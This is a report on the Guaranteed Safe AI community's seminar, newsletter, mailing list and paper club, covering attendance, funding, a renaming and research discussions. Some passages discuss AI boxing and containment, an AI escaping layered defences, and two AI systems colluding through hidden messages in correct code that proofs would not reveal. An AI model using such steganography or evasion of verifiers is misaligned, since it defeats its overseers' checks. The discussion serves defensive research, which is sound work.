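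Bengio's popularity explains only part of the fall, since the other seven talks of 2024 still averaged 56 registrations. Interest then levelled off, with the three sessions from March to May 2026 averaging 43, almost the same as in 2025. The number of subscribers kept rising, from about 230 in December 2024 to 289 a year later, though subscribers don't necessarily attend sessions.

The 13 sessions in 2024 and 2025 averaged 57 registrations. If 15–25 people usually attended, about 26–44% of registrants did. Some of the others may have watched the recordings, which had about 900 views and 76 hours of viewing in 2024, an average of about five minutes per view. The seminar's regular audience is probably a few dozen people.

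The funding request gives a much higher figure, about 600 registrations "over the past year". The request probably dates from autumn 2025, because it lists the mathematician Jobst Heitzig as a speaker, and Lummis announced Heitzig's October talk on the GSAI mailing list on 17 September. But Bengio's and Jaburi's talks in late 2024 and all six talks of 2025 had only 388 registrations in total. There were no sessions in the two months before Bengio's talk, so no 12-month period ending in autumn 2025 could have included 600 registrations.

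The figure does fit the total since the series began. The 490 registrations for 2024, 44 for January 2025 and 61 for July add up to 595. The request probably attached this running total to the wrong period. A prospective donor who believed the figure would have thought the seminar was more than twice as popular as it was.

### Speakers from outside the founding group

Fifteen people gave the 14 talks in 2024 and 2025, with two of them sharing a talk. Only four had signed the position paper: Omohundro, Bengio, Tan and Barrett. None of the three speakers from March to May 2026 had signed it. At the summit, seven of the nine listed speakers had.

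Some of the other speakers still had ties to the founders. Evan Miyazono, who spoke in July 2024, later helped organise the summit, and his organisation, Atlas Computing, had worked with Horizon Omega on events. Plaut worked at the centre that Stuart Russell directs. Martinez Suñé's project was a collaboration with Tan. According to Manifund's *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark*, Martinez Suñé had also been a fellow at PIBBSS, where Tan was a board member, and was about to join Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford. Abate was another signatory. Ehrenborg worked at PIBBSS and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which had paid for the summit.

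Several speakers, including Heitzig and a programmer who goes by GasStationManager, had no obvious tie of this kind. Heitzig proposed that AI systems should maximise a measure of people's long-term power to pursue their own goals. GasStationManager argued that AI systems should have to supply a machine-checkable proof with any code they write, because a hostile AI could do great harm with malicious code disguised as ordinary code. The participation of Teuber and Singh, who belong to the academic verification community, is a more important sign of the seminar's reach.

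The founders' sessions still drew more registrations. In 2024, Omohundro's and Bengio's sessions averaged 83 registrations, and the other five averaged about 65. In 2025, Tan and Barrett averaged 57, and the other four speakers averaged about 34. But Ehrenborg and Singh, who were not founders, each had more than 50 registrations in 2026.

The seminar has attracted speakers beyond the founders, but less is known about its audience. In a comment on the funding request, one supporter who had moved into AI safety from another scientific field called such seminars a crucial opportunity to meet people and present work, and noted that GSAI had little presence in other talk series and training programmes. Ronak Mehta, who had built the FVAPPS benchmark with Quinn Dougherty, also urged people to donate and praised Lummis's choice of speakers and topics.

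### One organiser and very little money

The seminar has always been cheap. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing catastrophic risks, gave it $6,000 to cover six months. Horizon Events paid for most of its other work that year itself, and in November it asked for donations on Manifund, a funding website for charitable projects (Horizon Events, 2024). It offered to run 12 seminars, an online conference and a newsletter in 2025 for $3,000 plus some of the founder's own money. Lummis would spend a day and a half a week on this work.

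The organisers reported in autumn 2025 that they had raised nothing for the seminar in the previous 12 months, and volunteers ran Horizon Omega throughout the year. Their second request on Manifund was more detailed than the first and described their plans at three levels of funding. With no donations, the series would continue "sporadically and without commitments". For $10,000, the organisers would commit to monthly seminars in 2026, at a cost of about $830 each. For $30,000, they would also hold a debate and social events, build a website for the field, and hire a part-time second organiser.

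This time donors responded, and Horizon Omega announced in its review of 2025 that it had secured money for the 2026 seminars. It thanked the crowdfunding contributors but did not give the amount. The seminar was its only project with funding for that year.

A grant-maker, the founder and a group of donors have funded the series. It has not depended on ARIA or the Beneficial AI Foundation, the two funders Dougherty singled out, so in this respect its funding is more secure than the summit's. But the total is tiny, and the seminar could become sporadic again if a few people decided not to donate.

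The seminar's dependence on Lummis is a greater weakness. When Lummis had an accident in 2024, nobody else took over and the seminar stopped for two months, evidently September and October. Horizon Events then rightly listed accidents and burnout among its risks in its funding request that November.

A longer gap followed, with no session between Martinez Suñé's talk on 9 January 2025 and Tan's on 10 July, although the organisers still called the series monthly. Horizon Omega gave no reason in its review, but the most likely one is a lack of money and time, since Lummis was unpaid and had other events to run. In June, for example, Horizon Omega helped to run a three-day workshop in Kentucky on the limits of controlling AI. The participants concluded that reliable control of fully autonomous systems eventually becomes impossible in principle, which is close to the opposite of what Tegmark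 and Omohundro had hoped to prove.

In autumn 2025 Horizon Omega handed over its newsletter on AI safety events, which had more than 1,000 subscribers, to another group, Alignment Ecosystem Development. The seminar has had no such handover. Lummis still sent out the invitations in spring 2026, and there is no public sign of the second organiser. On its record so far, the seminar fails the test of continuity, even though it has recovered from two interruptions.

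### Plans and results

The organisers have repeatedly proposed activities beyond the talks. In July 2024 they said they would try social sessions, or "mixers", with small groups for different themes, and hoped to host debate and criticism. That December, Lummis announced three plans for 2025: a regularly updated bibliography at guaranteedsafe.ai, a moderated debate between critics and supporters that would lead to a written dialogue, and occasional mixers. Horizon Omega's review of 2025 mentions none of them. The request for 2026 funding included all three again, now with four mixers and a website that would also collect code and talks.

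| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue the series after 2024 | Kept |
| 12 seminars in 2025 | 6 |
| Bibliography in 2025 | None reported; planned again for 2026 |
| Debate with critics in 2025 | None reported; planned again for 2026 |
| Mixers, first promised for 2024 | None reported; planned again for 2026 |

It would be harsh to blame Lummis for all of this, since Horizon Events asked for money to run the 12 seminars and received none. Six sessions by volunteers is a respectable number. The lack of debate is still a loss, because GSAI has well-informed critics, such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In the first two years, all the speakers presented their own approaches to safety, and none devoted a session to the case against GSAI, though critics could speak in the half-hour discussions.

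The lack of mixers matters even more for joint research. The organisers wrote in the funding request that the mixers were meant "to convert talks into collaborations", which suggests that they did not expect talks alone to produce collaborations. A listener on Zoom may ask the speaker a question, but has little chance to discover that another listener is working on the same problem. Horizon Events estimated that its 2024 online conference, which had 400 registered participants, led to 30–100 new professional connections. It has published no such estimate for the seminar.

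The 2026 programme seems to have started late, with Ehrenborg's talk on 12 March, so reaching 12 sessions for the year would require extra ones later on. Monthly talks by Teuber on 9 April and Singh on 14 May followed.

Publicity remained a weak point. The organisers listed Teuber's talk on the forum LessWrong in February, and a reader asked for help finding a link to the call in a comment under *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2026). The reader got a reply after the event, with a link to the recording. Teuber's session had the fewest registrations of the nine, although the highly technical title may have put off more people than the missing link.

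By mid-June 2026, registration was open for another session, *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon of the company Enclave Intelligence. Moon proposes to verify the software through which an AI system acts, so that the guarantee holds whatever the AI is like. The water tank example used a similar approach, in which a simple checker enforced the limits and a neural network was unrestricted within them.

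## The newsletter and its change of name

Like the seminar, GSAI's newsletter depended on one person. Quinn Dougherty started it in July 2024, three months after the seminar began, and was still writing it in mid-2026. By then it had a different name and a narrower subject.

In the first issue, Dougherty promised a monthly round-up of news, including "biased and wrong takes" and perhaps a remark on an older paper. Ben Goldhaber reviewed the draft and Steve Omohundro suggested the name, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, but Dougherty did the writing alone. The newsletter came out on Substack, with copies on the forum LessWrong. Readers could pay for a subscription to show support, but got nothing extra for it.

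Part of the bias came from Dougherty's career, in which proof assistants had played a big role. Dougherty admitted that this made plans that relied on them more attractive. The rest was deliberate. In September 2024 Dougherty invited suggestions for improving the newsletter, but not for including fewer biased opinions. In early 2025 Dougherty expected every colleague in GSAI to disagree strongly with at least one opinion in each issue.

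This was useful because most other writing about GSAI came from people promoting it. Dougherty was a supporter too, but said in the first issue that the position papers needed a roadmap, ideally with estimates of how many people each task would take. The same issue advertised the August seminar and called the speakers' proposal "pretty pie-in-the-sky". Google DeepMind had just announced that AlphaProof, an AI that writes proofs in Lean, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dougherty was wary because the company had not explained how it translated the problems into Lean.

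### Thirteen issues in 25 months

The newsletter was monthly for only four months.

| Months covered | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Welcome edition |
| August 2024 | On schedule |
| September 2024 | On schedule |
| October 2024 | Out by 28 October |
| November–December 2024 | Out on 24 January 2025, with an apology for the silence |
| January–February 2025 | Dougherty promised to stop combining months |
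| March–April 2025 | An apology for combining them again |
| May–June 2025 | Two months combined |
| July–October 2025 | Four months combined; last issue under the old name |
| November 2025 | First issue under the new name |
| Early 2026 | An apology for another long gap |
| April–May 2026 | A short issue with no research |
| June–July 2026 | Latest known issue |

The first long gap, between the October and November–December issues, lasted almost three months, judging by Dougherty's posts to the GSAI mailing list. The nine issues after the first four covered the next 21 months, an average of about one every ten weeks.

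The longest gap between issues was in the summer of 2025. In *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty blamed it mostly on an ankle broken in three places. Lummis's accident had similarly interrupted the seminar a year earlier, and neither the seminar nor the newsletter had a deputy. Dougherty invited readers to form a team and doubted that monthly issues could resume without one.

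The delays mattered more for grant deadlines than for papers, which are still worth reading two months late. In mid-2025 Dougherty apologised for giving readers little notice of a grant round that closed on 30 June, and an issue in early 2026 included a programme for security start-ups that had already stopped taking applications.

### Inside one issue

*May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a typical issue from before the change of name, has nine short items. Dougherty usually copied a paper's abstract, added a few sentences of explanation or opinion, and ended the issue with events and funding.

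The first item was about Morph, a company that had used AI to turn a large mathematical proof into 3,599 lines of Lean. Dougherty was impressed, but pointed out that people had first broken the proof into 67 smaller steps, and wanted to know how much computation the job had taken.

Morph had also published an essay promising "trustless alignment", the idea that if outsiders can check everything an AI produces, nobody has to trust how the company trained it. Dougherty thought this was boxing rather than alignment. Boxing means guarding the boundary between an AI and the world, and an aligned AI wouldn't need a guard. Dougherty wondered whether anyone outside LessWrong would care about the distinction. It does matter for GSAI, because the verifier is also a guard, and a hostile AI would look for whatever the verifier fails to check.

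Two new benchmarks tested how well AI could write verified programs in Lean. VERINA has 189 tasks and scores the program, the specification and the proof separately. Given one attempt at each task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 61.4% of the programs and 51.0% of the specifications right, but only 3.6% of the proofs. Proofs were much harder than specifications on these small programming puzzles, whereas Mike Dodds expected specifications to be harder for large systems.

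CLEVER, the other benchmark, has 161 problems. The AI must write a specification equivalent to a hidden one, then a program that provably meets it. The equivalence requirement guards against incomplete specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Dougherty noted that both benchmarks were partly attempts to fix such faults in an earlier benchmark the newsletter had covered.

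The next paper, on "proof-carrying code completions", was close to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for proof-carrying code. A language model on a company's server suggests code and has to supply a proof that the code is safe. The user's computer, which may be far less powerful, checks the proof. Most users can't write formal specifications, so the system automatically works out a condition for each dangerous operation. Suppose a program should open files only in a folder called "public". An attacker might ask for a file name that begins with instructions to go up two folders, and so reach the password file. The condition would be that the file's final location is inside "public", and the model would have to prove that this holds for every possible file name. In a case study, the prototype avoided this type of bug on the first attempt. Dougherty commented that anyone who had thought about GSAI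 would recognise the arrangement.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's new organisation, had just launched to build a "Scientist AI" along the lines of his seminar talk. Dougherty grouped it with ARIA's Safeguarded AI because both wanted to constrain AI with probabilistic assurances, but noted that LawZero emphasised certificates less. Dougherty also relayed an objection critics had made to earlier proposals for AI that only answers questions. They had argued that such an AI becomes an agent again if a user can put it in a loop and let it run other programs.

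Dougherty was least critical of Theorem, a company that uses AI to verify software. Its founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had led the paper on compact proofs, and Dougherty introduced them as "friends of the newsletter". Dougherty had seen some of their technology, called it "fantastic", and tried to avoid any project that Theorem could do better. Readers could not check that judgment. A well-connected author could give them early news of such work, but the newsletter had no editor to check what Dougherty wrote about friends.

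### The argument over promises and money

The newsletter's most substantial debate was in the January–February 2025 issue, where Dougherty responded to Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software against general properties and has about a million users. Dougherty thought Hatfield-Dodds made three sound points, but that none of them was a reason to give up on GSAI.

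Hatfield-Dodds had said that nobody could verify a neural network's weights, because even a small language model has billions of them, far more than the tools can handle. Dougherty agreed. The work on compact proofs had shown that, even for a toy network, the computation needed for a proof grew faster than the square of the number of possible inputs at each position, though slower than the cube. But Dougherty didn't want to verify networks. For Dougherty, GSAI meant only using AI to do formal verification, so the network could remain a black box, as in the water tank.

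A second, familiar objection was that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Dougherty had made a similar point for years, and called a mismatch between the specification and the world more dangerous than one between the specification and the program. In an example from the September 2024 issue, Lean can check that a flight program handles its numbers correctly, but not that the starting conditions will keep the plane from hitting a hillside. Dougherty thought that if superintelligence arrived quickly, people would die because of this gap, even if every GSAI project succeeded.

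Dougherty still thought the work worthwhile, because proof confines possible errors to that gap and leaves an attacker with fewer ways in. Dougherty aimed to add "nines" of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, and did not believe in 100% reliability. Nora Ammann defended GSAI differently in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the real world, and that GSAI makes these explicit so people can examine and improve them.

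Hatfield-Dodds's last objection was to building verified tools instead of general AI. He liked verified tools, but thought that machine learning would outperform them at many tasks, and that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a loop. Dougherty agreed that it was too late to restrict AI to tools, but said that most of GSAI did not depend on doing so. He conceded almost all the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, and called its section on DNA synthesis "a bit unhinged".

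Dougherty objected most to the word "overrated". Apart from ARIA and the Future of Life Institute's circle, funders had little interest in GSAI. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, was not interested. Neither was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although some of the position paper's authors took part in its grant-making. Dougherty asked whether Hatfield-Dodds thought GSAI already had too much money or was worried that it would get more.

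Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment that he had not been talking about money. His audience was mainly academics considering a move into AI safety, and he meant that the claims by GSAI's supporters, including those in the position paper, "often seem unrealistic". He had no strong opinion on the overall level of funding. He would generally favour projects that extended existing practice, which he thought were much more likely to produce useful results than attempts to build a new paradigm.

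So the two mostly agreed. GSAI had arguably both promised too much and had too little money. Dougherty was right that money was scarce. In July 2024, the newsletter's section on funding opportunities had carried the label "jk" (just kidding), because one source was closed, another's deadline had passed, and a grant-maker at Manifund had said he was pessimistic about GSAI. But Dougherty, who worked in the field and needed such grants, was hardly a neutral judge of whether funders were being unfair.

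### Why the name changed

Dougherty first raised the idea of a new name in the July to October 2025 issue. The old one was "not completely wrong", but Dougherty now had two more specific aims. The first was for AI security specialists to know what to ask of the formal-methods community in an emergency, and the second was for people in formal methods to regard AI security as their most important customer.

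The same issue, *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), also reported a setback for the original programme. ARIA had cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a single new organisation. Dougherty was surprised by the timing but did not give the cancellation as a reason for changing the name.

The next issue, in November 2025, was titled *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Dougherty still liked the position paper but gave three reasons for dropping its label. The first was that GSAI was "very scifi" and there was more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. Hatfield-Dodds had recommended something similar in his comment, though Dougherty did not mention him.

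Another reason for the change was that the word "guarantee" did not suggest "swiss cheese", a common image in safety engineering. Each defence is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If an AI must get past three defences to escape and each stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand succeeds when the defences fail independently. As many as one in ten could succeed if all three depend on the same mistaken assumption about the hardware. Dougherty saw formal methods as a source of good defences to combine with others, whereas "guarantee" suggests a single defence that never fails.

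People had chosen the word to avoid this problem. The September 2024 newsletter quoted a forum comment in favour of "guarantee" over "provable", on the grounds that a shop can guarantee its goods without claiming to have proved anything. After a year or so of explaining the term to newcomers, Dougherty evidently found that it still implied too much.

The third reason was that AI security deserved direct attention. Dougherty used the term for boxing, not for research into using AI to attack computers. The newsletter moved to the website of Forall, Dougherty's small contracting firm, which aims to strengthen infrastructure against increasingly capable AI. One of its goals is cloud software that meets SL5, a proposed standard for security against attacks by the most capable states.

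Dougherty told readers that the scope would stay largely the same, and it did in the November issue. Four of its papers introduced benchmarks for verified code, and another was about checking an AI's reasoning in Lean. But Dougherty had asked an AI to rewrite most of the abstracts in the style of a chivalric romance.

### The issues of 2026

Secure program synthesis is the generation of code together with evidence that it meets a security specification. By early 2026, so many people were writing about it that Dougherty gave up trying to cover it and decided that the newsletter would concentrate on applications to AI security. The important question was whether advances in verified code would reach AI security, and Dougherty advised readers to assume that they wouldn't unless someone made it happen.

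The items in that issue fit the narrower subject. One was a minimal program for running AI models on seL4, the verified operating-system core. Dougherty had already used it in a simulated network, and joked that its security made its output hard for other programs to read. Others described ways to detect someone smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre. The issue also included a benchmark of 500 proof tasks from 23 real projects, for people who prefer to verify ordinary software.

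Dougherty had also become much more worried about attacks. In spring 2025 the newsletter had discussed an estimate that repairing all security-relevant open-source software would take about $1 billion of AI use, excluding staff and testing. Dougherty doubted this was good value, because such software was already fairly robust. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had only 18 reported vulnerabilities in 2024. A year later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said Anthropic's Opus model was better than he was at finding unknown vulnerabilities. Dougherty now thought attackers had the advantage, and declared readers "conscripted into the secure program synthesis army".

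In November 2025 Dougherty announced that a "Funder of Presently Undisclosed Provenance" would support the newsletter for six months with a grant for communications and strategy. Dougherty did not disclose the amount. The secrecy was awkward because the newsletter told readers who was funding the field, yet they couldn't tell whether its own funder had an interest in what Dougherty covered. There is no sign that the grant affected the contents, and it didn't make the newsletter more frequent. If the six months began in November, they included at most two more issues.

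The second of these, in May, was a hurried list of news and opportunities that Dougherty wanted to send out before a hackathon ended that weekend. Some people had been saying that Dougherty was not doing the best possible job, and that there was room for competition or even "a coup", so Dougherty began by offering to help anyone who wanted to try. Dougherty also hoped that someone would start a separate newsletter on secure program synthesis.

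Nobody seems to have taken over the newsletter. The most recent issue on Quinn Dougherty's forum profile is for June and July 2026, with the plainer title *AI Security via Formal Methods*, and there is no public sign of a later issue or a successor. A new author could have taken over the subscriber list but would have found the newsletter's conversational style hard to reproduce. Dougherty wrote on the forum that about half the reasons people gave for liking the newsletter came down to that style, which reassured them that an AI had not written it.

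### Retreat or a larger audience

The change of name might look like a retreat from GSAI by the person who had written about it most regularly. The position paper proposed guarantees about an AI's effects on the world, which require a world model. AI security, as Dougherty understands it, requires much weaker guarantees. In the water tank example, it would mean proving that the valve's software has no bugs and that nobody can tamper with it, but not that the tank will never overflow.

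But the newsletter had never been mainly about world models. Dougherty was sceptical of the strong version of verification from the first issue, and by early 2025 was describing GSAI as a set of tactics for handling black boxes. Only two of the nine items in the May–June 2025 issue, on LawZero and Safeguarded AI, were about programmes centred on world models. The new name therefore fit Dougherty's coverage better than the old one. Dougherty had not turned against the rest of GSAI, either. In the first issue of 2026, Dougherty called Safeguarded AI "controversial scifi" but welcomed Ammann's appointment as its director, because she was likely to apply formal methods to AI security.

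The practical part of the programme, using AI to verify software, did find a larger audience. On one benchmark in the November 2025 issue, AI's success rate at verification in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Harmonic, a company whose AI writes Lean proofs, had raised $120 million in its latest funding round. Dougherty expected most such companies to move from mathematics to software in 2026, and in May he welcomed three new ones.

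The best evidence came from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic worked with Theorem, the company whose launch Dougherty had announced in June 2025. The paper's authors included Gross, Agrawal and Carlini.

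GSAI may not have created this audience. Anthropic explained the work more simply, saying that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Companies would have wanted verified software for that reason even if nobody had written the position paper. There are also no public subscriber figures to show whether the newsletter gained readers after the change of name.

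The second reading is still more accurate, because Dougherty kept the part of GSAI that was starting to work, and people with more money took up that work.

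## The mailing list and the paper club

Supporters of GSAI could write to one another on a public Google Group called guaranteed-safe-ai, whereas the seminar and the newsletter each let one person address many. Members used this mailing list to share papers, advertise events and sometimes argue about research. It is unclear who opened the group or when, but members were using it by 21 August 2024.

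The group's archive contained 219 conversations by September 2025, but 189 of them had ended by 25 October 2024. The group is probably not much older than the term GSAI, which became public in May 2024. Even if it opened as early as the Bletchley summit of November 2023, members had about 16 conversations a month in the first year and fewer than three a month over the next eleven months.

### Who posted and who replied

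The 30 most recent conversations in that archive cover those eleven quieter months. Orpheus Lummis and Quinn Dougherty started 17 of them.

| Who started the conversation | Conversations | Drew a reply from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Orpheus Lummis | 9 | 0 |
| Quinn Dougherty | 8 | 2 |
| Evan Miyazono | 3 | 0 |
| Marta Bieńkiewicz | 3 | 0 |
| Andy Williams | 2 | 0 |
| Five people with one each | 5 | 4 |
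| Total | 30 | 6 |

Roughly 24 of the 30 were announcements or shared links. Most of Lummis's were seminar invitations, and only Lummis ever replied to them, usually with a link to the recording. Bieńkiewicz advertised another organisation's seminars on cooperation between AI systems. In *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, Dougherty (2025) shared an essay on AI tools for reducing existential risk and said it needed only "a little nudging" to support GSAI, but nobody replied.

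People who posted only once did much better, mostly because they asked for something. Jobst Heitzig asked who was going to a conference. Agustín Martinez Suñé posted about SafePlanBench, a benchmark in progress, and Miyazono replied the next day with a personal contribution of $500. Members were evidently still reading the list, and some would respond when a post called for it.

By this count, the list relied on two people. Without them it would have had 13 new conversations in eleven months. The count doesn't cover private replies or how many people read the messages. In *paper + opportunity for current grad students*, Miyazono (2025) offered to nominate students to write a paper with an established figure in GSAI. Nobody answered publicly, but Miyazono had invited members to send students directly, so the post could still have led to joint work. The archive's view counts don't measure readership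 either, because members can read everything by email; one six-message exchange had a single view.

The 30 conversations also come from after the decline, so they are a poor guide to the busier period before it.

### Research on the list

That six-message exchange took place in August 2024. Omohundro (2024) circulated the abstract of a talk in *Formal Verification in Scientific Computing*, about proving that a C program's numerical solution of a differential equation is close to the true one. This matters for GSAI because many world models consist of such equations, and a sound model is of little use if the computer solves its equations wrongly. Dougherty replied within ten minutes that the best existing code was a strong reason to do mechanical engineering in Coq, an older proof assistant, rather than in Lean.

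In a discussion that lasted 47 minutes, Omohundro pointed to SciLean, an early library for scientific computing in Lean. Dougherty thought it solved a different problem and saw two possible futures for it. It could call the numerical libraries that engineers already use and state what each one requires and guarantees, so that people could prove that the scientific reasoning built on them was correct. Or it could replace those libraries with ones proven correct, which Dougherty considered harder to justify because the existing ones had been tested for decades.

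A week later, Omohundro told the list that online debates about GSAI had revealed many misunderstandings of physics and engineering models. He planned to write a document about them and asked for topics. Heitzig replied to *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics and engineering* (Omohundro, 2024) with the familiar objection that a proof covers only a model, and asked what the "guarantee" guaranteed. Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suited human behaviour or unique events such as existential catastrophes, and preferred to plan for the worst case. Nobody answered Heitzig on the list, but Omohundro had asked for suggestions by email and may have replied there.

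The best research discussion among the 30 recent conversations began in July 2025 with *contributing to an open problems list* (Kumar, 2025). Yudhister Joel Kumar was collecting open problems for ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory, and asked for some on formal verification. Dougherty admitted to struggling with such lists, because much of the work was basic engineering to get better results out of language models, but offered two suggestions.

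One was to build the GSAI arrangement for toy problems. Researchers could then study how people write specifications and read proofs, and try to break the system's security. Dougherty had once unsuccessfully asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to do this in the video game Minecraft.

The other concerned hidden messages. Two AI systems could collude through code that does its job correctly. For example, one system could write a number as x to mean "yes" and as x + 0 to mean "no". Both versions give the same result, so a proof that the result is correct would not reveal the message. Dougherty sketched a certificate that two programs give the same result and match in length, number of steps and whether they have unused inputs. This would catch x + 0 but not a pair such as 2 + 4 and 4 + 2, which match on all these counts and could still carry a "yes" or a "no". Dougherty called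 the notes unsatisfying and hoped for weak guarantees at most.

Kumar thanked Dougherty, promised to follow up privately, and asked to hear from anyone working on world models in ARIA's programme. No one else joined in publicly, although specialists in programming languages could have worked on the problem.

### The paper club

Dougherty wanted more regular discussion than the list provided, and proposed a monthly paper club in the first issue of the newsletter. Dougherty's shortlist included a paper on proving theorems with language models and one on contracts between the learned parts of a system.

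The earliest known session was on 19 September 2024. It covered a paper on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and on proving a system safe part by part. Someone summarised the paper with slides for 20 minutes, and then the group discussed it. Dougherty planned to hold sessions on the third Thursday of each month.

Members could vote on what to read next, under the rule that "suggesting is volunteering". In *mild democracy for October's paperclub*, Dougherty (2024) offered either a paper on AI models that prove their answers or a joint study of aviation software, which would need several presenters. Kumar asked why the club should study aviation instead of well-known verified software such as seL4 or the C compiler CompCert. Dougherty answered that aviation software has to deal with physics, and that its secrecy made it suitable for a group because more people could search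 for public documents. Jason Gross added that aviation was one of CompCert's main customers. Kris Carlson advised the club to accept recommendations only from people who had read the paper.

The people at the September session preferred the paper on self-proving models, and Syed Jafri volunteered to make the slides. Lewis Hammond knew one of its authors, Orr Paradise, a graduate student at Berkeley, and offered to invite him. Paradise joined the session on 17 October. Jafri called the discussion "really lively" in the *October Paper Club* thread (Dougherty, 2024).

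None of the seven people who posted in the club's two threads had signed the position paper. The club was therefore much more open than the March 2025 summit, where most of the listed speakers were signatories.

### Models that prove their answers

The October paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), addresses the gap between a model's average accuracy and the reliability of a single answer. If a language model that scores 90% on algebra tests gives a student the answer 42, the student can't know from that score whether 42 is right. The paper proposes training the model to prove to a verifier that its answers are correct, as well as to produce them. The verifier is a simple handwritten program that may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects an answer.

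The verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness means that some honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with probability above a small limit s.

The paper's experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a model outputs 6 for 30 and 42. It can prove this by supplying the numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the sum and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. Proving an answer of 3 would require whole numbers u and v with 30u + 42v = 3. None exist, because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 6, so no model could prove that answer, however capable it is.

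In this example s is zero. In general, if the model convinces the verifier on a share β of all questions, it must be right on at least a share β − s of them. With β = 90% and s = 1%, that is 89%. But even with a sound verifier, an accepted answer may not be trustworthy. Suppose a model is right, and proves it, on only 1% of questions. If 1% of its wrong answers also get through, about half the accepted answers will be wrong, so the user needs either a good model or a very small s.

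Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of successful exchanges with the verifier, or practise with the verifier and get a reward whenever it succeeds. In the latest version of the paper, they describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method.

The paper appealed to this group probably because, like the position paper, it relies on a small trusted checker and allows the AI to be completely opaque. In Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI (2024), Dougherty explained that some people in GSAI wanted assurance only about the code that AI writes, and others about the learned model itself. Dougherty thought the method was promising for the second camp but a long way from working on anything beyond toy problems. More computing power would not solve the specification problem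 that Mike Dodds described, because the verifier would still need an exact definition of a correct answer.

### Comparing two random programs

For November, Dougherty chose *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* (Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues, 2024). Hoare logic is a set of rules for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another will hold afterwards. A relational version compares two programs, and a probabilistic one allows them to make random choices. Cryptographers had used a logic with both features for about 15 years, but its conditions could only be true or false, and the paper replaced them with numbers.

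A statement in the new logic, eRHL, has the form {φ} C ~ D {ψ}. C and D are the programs, φ is a number that depends on their starting states, and ψ is a number that depends on their final states. The statement is true if some way of pairing the programs' random outcomes makes the average of ψ at most φ.

Suppose program C tosses a fair coin and program D tosses one that lands heads 60% of the time. Let ψ be 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. If the tosses are independent, the results differ half the time. But a single random number between 0 and 1 can determine both tosses, so that C shows heads below 0.5 and D shows heads below 0.6. Each coin keeps its original probability of heads, and the results now differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The average of ψ is then 0.1, so φ can be 0.1, and the probability of any event differs by at most 10 percentage points between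 the programs.

The older logic could not prove that some programs behave identically, because it had to match their random choices one to one. It could not show that drawing a pair of random bits at once is the same as drawing them one after the other. It also failed on programs that redraw until they get an acceptable value. For example, rerolling a die after every six gives the same result as a fair choice from one to five, but the number of rolls varies. Avanzini and colleagues show that eRHL can prove both equivalences. They also show that, for programs that finish with probability 1, every true bound of this kind on the difference can be proved in eRHL.

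This suited GSAI because many of its guarantees are bounds on probabilities. In the water tank example, suppose engineers have proved that a simple controller has at most a 1% chance of letting the tank overflow. If they can also prove that replacing it with an AI controller changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.5 percentage points, they can conclude that the AI's risk is at most 1.5% without analysing the AI from scratch.

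Using eRHL this way would still be difficult. Even when a proof exists, it can be hard to find, particularly if one of the programs is a large neural network. The logic also covers only random choices from lists of separate values, so engineers would have to round a continuously varying water level. And both programs would run inside the same world model, so a proof wouldn't show whether that model is right, which was Heitzig's question.

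Dougherty had good taste in papers. Avanzini and colleagues presented theirs in January 2025 at POPL, a leading programming-languages conference. MIT lecture slides list the self-proving paper under NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

### After the autumn of 2024

Dougherty announced the November paper on 28 October for a session that would have fallen on 21 November, but it is unclear whether the session took place. No call for another session had appeared on the list by September 2025, so the club probably lasted two or three months. It might have continued through calendar invitations, which Dougherty had considered using. But Dougherty was also organising the Proof Scaling Meeting for early December and let the newsletter lapse until late January, so the club most likely stopped for lack of time. Nobody took over the organising, although Jafri had shown that someone else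 could prepare a session.

The October session had a small sequel in February 2025, when Ronak Mehta returned to the thread with an invitation from FAR.AI. Paradise and his co-author, Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, were to present the paper to a small group of specialists in Berkeley. The talk gave club members near Berkeley, the only ones who could attend, a second chance to work with the authors.

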